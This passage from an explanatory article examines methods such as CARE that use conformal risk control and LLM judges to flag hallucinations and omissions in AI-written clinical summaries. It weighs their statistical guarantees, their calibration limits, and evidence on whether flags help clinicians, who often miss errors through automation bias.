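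Models can often identify doubt when prompted directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level of certainty to 78% of 500 pairs, though it did worse on "possible" than on "absent". A separate check after the summary is written might therefore restore some of the lost words. Du and colleagues propose such checks for future work, along with training models to preserve the doctor's certainty.

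## Can missed errors be kept below a set limit?

Software that scores sentences still needs a threshold for flagging them. Flagging more sentences catches more errors but leaves the clinician with more to reread. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that missed errors stay below a chosen limit, and it has worked in tests on several kinds of medical summary. However, the limit holds only on average and only for errors as defined in the labels. It also isn't yet clear that flags lead clinicians to correct more errors.

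### From labels to flags

*CARE* describes a system of the same name that checks finished summaries. Bedi, Lin and colleagues built it, mostly at Stanford University. The system works with any summarising model because it leaves the model and the draft unchanged.

1. GPT-5, a strong model, reads a set of example records and their summaries, and labels each summary sentence as supported or hallucinated.
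2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper LLM judge, rates each of the same sentences five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average is the sentence's support score.
3. Software compares the scores with the labels and chooses a threshold.
4. For each new summary, only the cheaper judge runs, and software flags every sentence with a score at or below the threshold.

In the pneumonia example, the judge might rate "Please take it for seven more days" as unsupported four times and partly supported once. The sentence would then score 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

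### Choosing the threshold

A document counts as a miss if its summary contains at least one hallucination that the software didn't flag. CARE uses the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule:

(misses + 1) ÷ (labelled documents + 1) ≤ limit

Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled documents and sets a limit of 15%. The threshold can leave at most 14 misses, because 14 misses give 15 ÷ 101, or 0.149, while 15 misses give 16 ÷ 101, or 0.158, which is over the limit. The table illustrates the choice of threshold with invented numbers of misses.

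| Threshold | Misses in 100 documents | (Misses + 1) ÷ 101 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 0.218 | No |
| 0.4 | 15 | 0.158 | No |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.149 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.099 | Yes |

The software would choose 0.5, because 0.7 also meets the limit but flags more sentences.

The rule adds 1 because nobody has checked the next patient's summary, so the calculation treats it as a miss. If the next document comes from the same population as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, and its chance of being a miss is on average no higher than the limit. The extra 1 also means a stricter limit needs more labelled documents. Even with no misses, a hospital needs 6 documents for a limit of 15% and 99 for a limit of 1%.

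This argument holds however good the judge is, but a poor judge has to flag more sentences to meet the limit. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the software had to flag every sentence in both datasets. With an entailment model as the judge, it flagged 40% to 74% of sentences, depending on the dataset. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a guaranteed limit on missed errors for a tool that saves no work because it flags every sentence.

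Choosing a threshold without labelled examples is risky too. In five of seven tests, a standard threshold of 0.5 left a missed hallucination in more than 15% of documents. In one of the other two, an entailment model met the limit only by flagging 58% of the sentences in radiology summaries.

### Why omissions need two thresholds

CARE finds omissions by scoring the sentences of the source record. GPT-5 first labels whether each sentence belongs in a good summary, using the human-written reference summary as a guide, and whether the model's summary covers it. CARE counts a sentence as an omission if it belongs in a good summary but the model's summary doesn't cover it.

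The judge then gives each source sentence a score for importance and a score for being missing from the summary. CARE shows the sentence to the reviewer only if both scores are high enough. In the pneumonia example, the lung nodule should score high on both. The metformin prescription is also important, but the summary mentions it, so the reviewer doesn't need to see it again.

Developers can't set one threshold first and add the other afterwards. Suppose the importance threshold alone misses 10% of omissions, which is within a 15% limit. Adding a second threshold can only remove sentences from the reviewer's list. If it removes another 10% of the omissions, the total missed is 20%. When the researchers set the thresholds this way, the average share of missed omissions was between 19% and 50%, above the limit in all five datasets.

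CARE therefore chooses the two thresholds together, using a procedure called learn-then-test. Each threshold has 21 possible values, which makes 441 pairs. Before looking at any results, the researchers order the pairs from those that let the most sentences through to those that let the fewest through. Software tests each pair in turn, checking whether the true average share of missed omissions could still be above 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that shows reviewers the fewest sentences. The researchers can then be 95% confident that the chosen pair meets the limit.

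This procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents. A pair passes only if its result would be very unlikely, with a probability of at most 0.05, were the true rate above the limit. The best possible result is to miss no omissions in any document, and the test gives that result a probability of 0.85 multiplied by itself once per document:

- 18 documents: 0.85¹⁸ = 0.054
- 19 documents: 0.85¹⁹ = 0.046

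With 18 labelled documents for calibration, even a perfect result can't pass, so CARE shows the reviewer the whole record. Calibrating on more documents reduces how much the reviewer has to read. The doctor-patient conversations in ACI-Bench average 52 sentences, of which CARE showed 34 after calibration on 25 documents, 22 after 50 and about 17 after 75.

### Results on five kinds of summary

The researchers tested CARE on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, with a limit of 15% for both kinds of error. For omissions, the limit applies to the average share of omitted sentences that CARE fails to show. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test documents. "Found" means that CARE flagged the hallucination or showed the omitted sentence to the reviewer.

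| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations found | Documents with a missed hallucination | Source sentences shown | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC) | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Hospital notes (private collection) | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 90.9% |
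| Research articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 92.1% |

The hallucination flags are easy to manage, since a reviewer would check an average of one to eight sentences per summary. The published error rates imply that 22% to 49% of the flags mark real hallucinations.

Checking for omissions takes much more reading when records are long. In the private collection, a hospital stay has an average of 24.5 notes with 358 sentences, and CARE would show the reviewer 236 of them. At that rate, physicians would have had about 90,000 sentences to read in ten weeks for the 384 discharges that TechTarget reports for the Stanford pilot. About 19% of the sentences shown in this collection repeat something already on the list, so hiding duplicates would reduce the reading a little.

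Finding 90% of the omissions would require reading about 90% of the sentences in the MIMIC notes if they were picked at random, but only 62% with CARE. Even so, a physician with a full ward is unlikely to read 62% of the record for every patient.

One ACI-Bench case shows what a reviewer would see. A 58-year-old man had gone to the emergency room with shortness of breath after playing tennis in hot weather. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 sentences in the summary of his follow-up visit, including both that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinations. One of those was advice to monitor his blood pressure and report any changes. CARE also flagged 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation. Two of these were omissions, including the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery.

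The light workload in the table may not carry over to newer models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries, CARE still met the limit, but it had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences, compared with about 14% for Llama on the same two datasets. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. Some of these sentences may be reasonable clinical inferences, and whether those count as hallucinations is disputed.

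### Rejecting, deleting or selecting text

A hospital could instead use a threshold to reject whole summaries. In tests with the same limit, one rule rejected summaries whose lowest support score was too low, and another rejected those whose average score was too low. The rules rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the dataset and the rule, with the highest rate coming from the lowest-score rule on ACI-Bench. Both rules can meet the limit, but they discard many good drafts because of one doubtful sentence.

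Another option is to delete the doubtful statements. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes conformal factuality, an earlier method that Mohri and Hashimoto developed for answers to questions. The method splits an answer into claims and deletes those that score below a threshold, so that all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability.

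Deleting claims from a medical summary can replace a false statement with an omission. If software deleted the incorrect instruction "Please take it for seven more days", the patient would have no duration instead of a wrong one. Deletion also removes some true statements, and a reader can't see that they are gone. If the software flags the claim instead, the clinician can look up the correct duration.

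Kuwahara and colleagues instead use a threshold to select text from the source. Their method scores each source sentence for importance and copies those that reach the threshold into the summary. To set the threshold, software finds the highest value for each labelled document that would still keep a required share of its important sentences. With 100 documents and a 15% limit, it then uses the 15th lowest of these values. This leaves at most 14 documents with too little important content, the same number of failures CARE's hallucination rule allows.

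Copying sentences word for word leaves little room for hallucination, but the result may not read smoothly. The researchers suggest having a language model rewrite the selected sentences, but concede that the model isn't guaranteed to keep all the important content. The rewriting could also introduce hallucinations.

Importance scores alone are less efficient for reviewing an existing draft. When Bedi and colleagues adapted the approach to find omissions, reviewers would have had to read 57% of each ACI-Bench conversation instead of 29%, because the list included important sentences the summary already covered.

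### An average over patients

The 15% limit applies to the average across all documents, so the chance of a missed hallucination in one patient's summary can be higher than 15%. It could be much higher for a complicated patient with a long record, offset by lower risks for simpler cases.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, show how this can happen. They used one threshold to delete doubtful claims from texts about inventions and landmarks. The method met its target for the two categories combined, but it was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. Adjusting the threshold to each prompt made the results more even, but the researchers needed several hundred examples per category. A hospital may not have that many labelled summaries for each type of patient.

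A system can meet the omission limit and still miss omissions in many individual documents. CARE missed an average of 10.4% of the omissions in each set of MIMIC notes, but it missed at least one in 63% of the sets. In the private collection, it missed at least one in 94% of documents. CARE more often catches every omission in short records, but when it fails on one, it can miss a large share. It missed at least half of the omissions in about one in 20 ACI-Bench conversations.

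The limit also doesn't account for severity, so a missed lung nodule counts the same as a missed remark about a minor symptom that has gone away. Bedi and colleagues explain that the method could give dangerous errors more weight, but their datasets have no clinically validated severity ratings. A hospital could also set a lower limit for the parts of a summary where errors do the most harm, such as the discharge medications.

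### Do clinicians agree with the labels?

CARE's limit applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5. If GPT-5 labels a false statement in the calibration examples as correct, the calculation also treats it as correct. Two clinicians therefore labelled 46 of the documents independently.

In the ACI-Bench summaries, one clinician marked 32 hallucinated sentences and the other marked 28, and GPT-5 missed about half of each clinician's list. For hallucinations alone, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 between GPT-5 and the clinicians and 0.80 between the two clinicians. On supported sentences, GPT-5 and the clinicians had an F1 score of 0.97, but about 95% of the sentences were supported, so this score can be high even when GPT-5 misses many hallucinations.

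CARE caught more of the hallucinations that the clinicians identified than GPT-5's labels did, because it flags any sentence with a low support score, even one that GPT-5 would have accepted. The two clinicians' lists had 83 entries in total across the three datasets, and CARE flagged 73 (88%). CARE missed at least one hallucination in 11% of the 46 documents according to one clinician and 9% according to the other, both within the limit.

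On ACI-Bench, though, the figures were 20% and 27% (three and four of 15 documents). This could be chance, because a true rate of 15% would produce four or more misses about one time in six. Most of the 46 documents had also been used to set the thresholds, so they weren't a fully independent test.

The clinicians found it harder to agree on omissions. In the MIMIC hospital notes, CARE missed just under 10% of the omissions on each clinician's list. In the ACI-Bench conversations, it missed 6.7% of the omissions on one clinician's list and 21% of those on the other's. Whether a hospital stays within its limit could therefore depend on which doctor identifies the omissions.

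The hardest errors to control are those that both AI models accept. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same family, so they may miss similar errors. Of the 19 ACI-Bench hallucinations that GPT-5 overlooked, 7 also got a perfect support score from the judge. In a deliberately pessimistic test of how much this could matter, the researchers removed hallucination labels mainly from sentences that the judge tended to accept, then calibrated again. The share of documents with a missed hallucination rose to 16% or 17% on two datasets and to 27% on the private collection, whose labels no clinician had checked.

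A hospital can avoid the problem by having clinicians label the calibration documents. The labeling could take dozens of hours, as with Reverse Probing, and longer if the clinicians had to read each patient's whole record.

### When the records or the sample change

The guarantee assumes that new documents resemble the calibration documents. To see what happens when they don't, the researchers calibrated CARE on the shorter records in each dataset and tested it on the longer ones. In the private collection, 17.5% of the tested documents had a missed hallucination. Calibrating on long records and testing on short ones kept the rate below 15% in every dataset, probably because a longer document gives the software more chances to miss something.

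Omission thresholds transferred better. When the researchers calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the average share of missed omissions stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the remaining case. But the limit isn't guaranteed to hold on a different dataset, and a threshold set on other data can leave reviewers with more text to check than they need. A hospital would therefore need new labelled examples whenever it changed its summarising model or started using the tool on a different kind of record.

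The calibration sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the usual conformal guarantee averages over many possible calibration samples as well as many patients. The guarantee would apply directly to a hospital that collected a new sample before every use, but in practice a hospital will calibrate once and keep the same threshold for months.

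They demonstrated the problem with microscope images of colon tissue. For each image, a model suggested a set of one or more tissue types, which was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With calibration samples of 10 images, the rate averaged above 90% across samples, but 19% of the samples led to a rate below 85%. Shortfalls that large disappeared only with samples of 200.

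The critique applies to CARE's hallucination threshold. If a hospital sets the threshold using 100 labelled documents and a limit of 15%, there could be up to an 8% chance that the threshold misses a hallucination in more than 20% of future documents, according to a formula that Kladny and colleagues cite. With 350 documents, the size of CARE's larger calibration sets, the chance is below 1%.

Learn-then-test largely answers this objection, because its 95% confidence applies to the particular sample that the hospital collected. Kladny and colleagues note that their arguments don't generally hold for learn-then-test. CARE already uses it for omissions, and a hospital could do the same for hallucinations. With a simple binomial test, the hospital would allow at most 8 misses in 100 documents instead of 14, because a true miss rate of 15% would produce 8 or fewer only 2.8% of the time. Clinicians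 would then have more flags to check.

### Do flags help reviewers?

Bedi and colleagues also tested CARE's flags in a small randomised study. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries from ACI-Bench and the MIMIC notes. CARE's flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews. In each review, the clinician highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

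| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is the paper's main result, but it doesn't show that clinicians found more omissions. It counts an omission as covered if CARE showed it, even if the clinician ignored it. CARE alone showed 56.7% of the omissions. Suppose the clinicians had ignored the flags and still found 50.4%, independently of what CARE showed. The combined figure would have been:

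1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) = 78.5%

This is almost exactly the reported result, so we can't infer from the combined figure that clinicians used the flags at all.

The clinicians' own detection rate is more informative. It rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, but a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. One clinician's rate barely changed (70% to 71%), while the other two each improved by about 13 points. The flags may well have helped, but three clinicians are too few to be sure.

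There is no sign that the flags reduced omissions in the final summaries. When GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. No clinician scored the final versions.

The results for hallucinations are similar. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences with CARE and 47% without it. But with CARE, they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had caused the improvement, we would expect clinicians to have edited the flagged hallucinations more often. The flags don't seem to have made them neglect the rest of the text.

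The effect may have been weak partly because most of the omission flags were false alarms. CARE showed about 25 source sentences per review, and GPT-5 had labelled only 17.7% of them as omissions. The clinicians' own highlights were no more precise, at 15.2%, which suggests that the clinicians and GPT-5 often disagreed about what mattered. One clinician also reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, and so would have had little use for the flags.

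The study used an earlier version of CARE, so the current version might do better or worse. It also used benchmark records, and the reviewers worked without the interruptions of a hospital ward.

### How often do clinicians miss errors in drafts?

Reviewers need help because they miss many errors in AI drafts. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

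The physicians knew the messages were simulated and no patient would be harmed, so they might have been more careful in real life. But a message is much shorter than a hospital record, so it should be easier to check.

Clinicians may also trust a draft because it is well written. Researchers call the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking "automation bias". This bias could help explain why the AI-written summaries at NYU Langone still had extra hallucinations after editing. William Small, the study's lead author, warns in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct.

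Training doesn't fully protect against this. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that, for half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though the course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial tested advice on a diagnosis, not drafts for editing, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

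In everyday work, many clinicians don't check everything. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), users of generative AI verified an average of 70% of the text it drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more. Checking only part of the text isn't necessarily careless, since experienced users may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey couldn't show whether they did.

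Review can still remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and medicine, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Hallucinations usually read like the rest of the summary, so they lack the odd wording that misheard words often produce.

References to the source might make checking easier, but clinicians don't always follow them. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians summaries of heart failure patients' records, each ending with a list of its source notes. The physicians could also open the full record, but they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions about the patients. They answered about as accurately with access to the summaries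 (86.7%) as with only the record (88.1%), so relying on the summaries did no measurable harm. But the summaries contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether the references would have helped the physicians find errors.

The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to use them, and some wanted the source to appear when they hovered over a reference. CARE could similarly show the relevant source passage beside each flagged sentence. To test whether this makes summaries safer, researchers could plant known errors in drafts, show the flags to half the reviewers, and compare how many errors remain in the versions each group signs.
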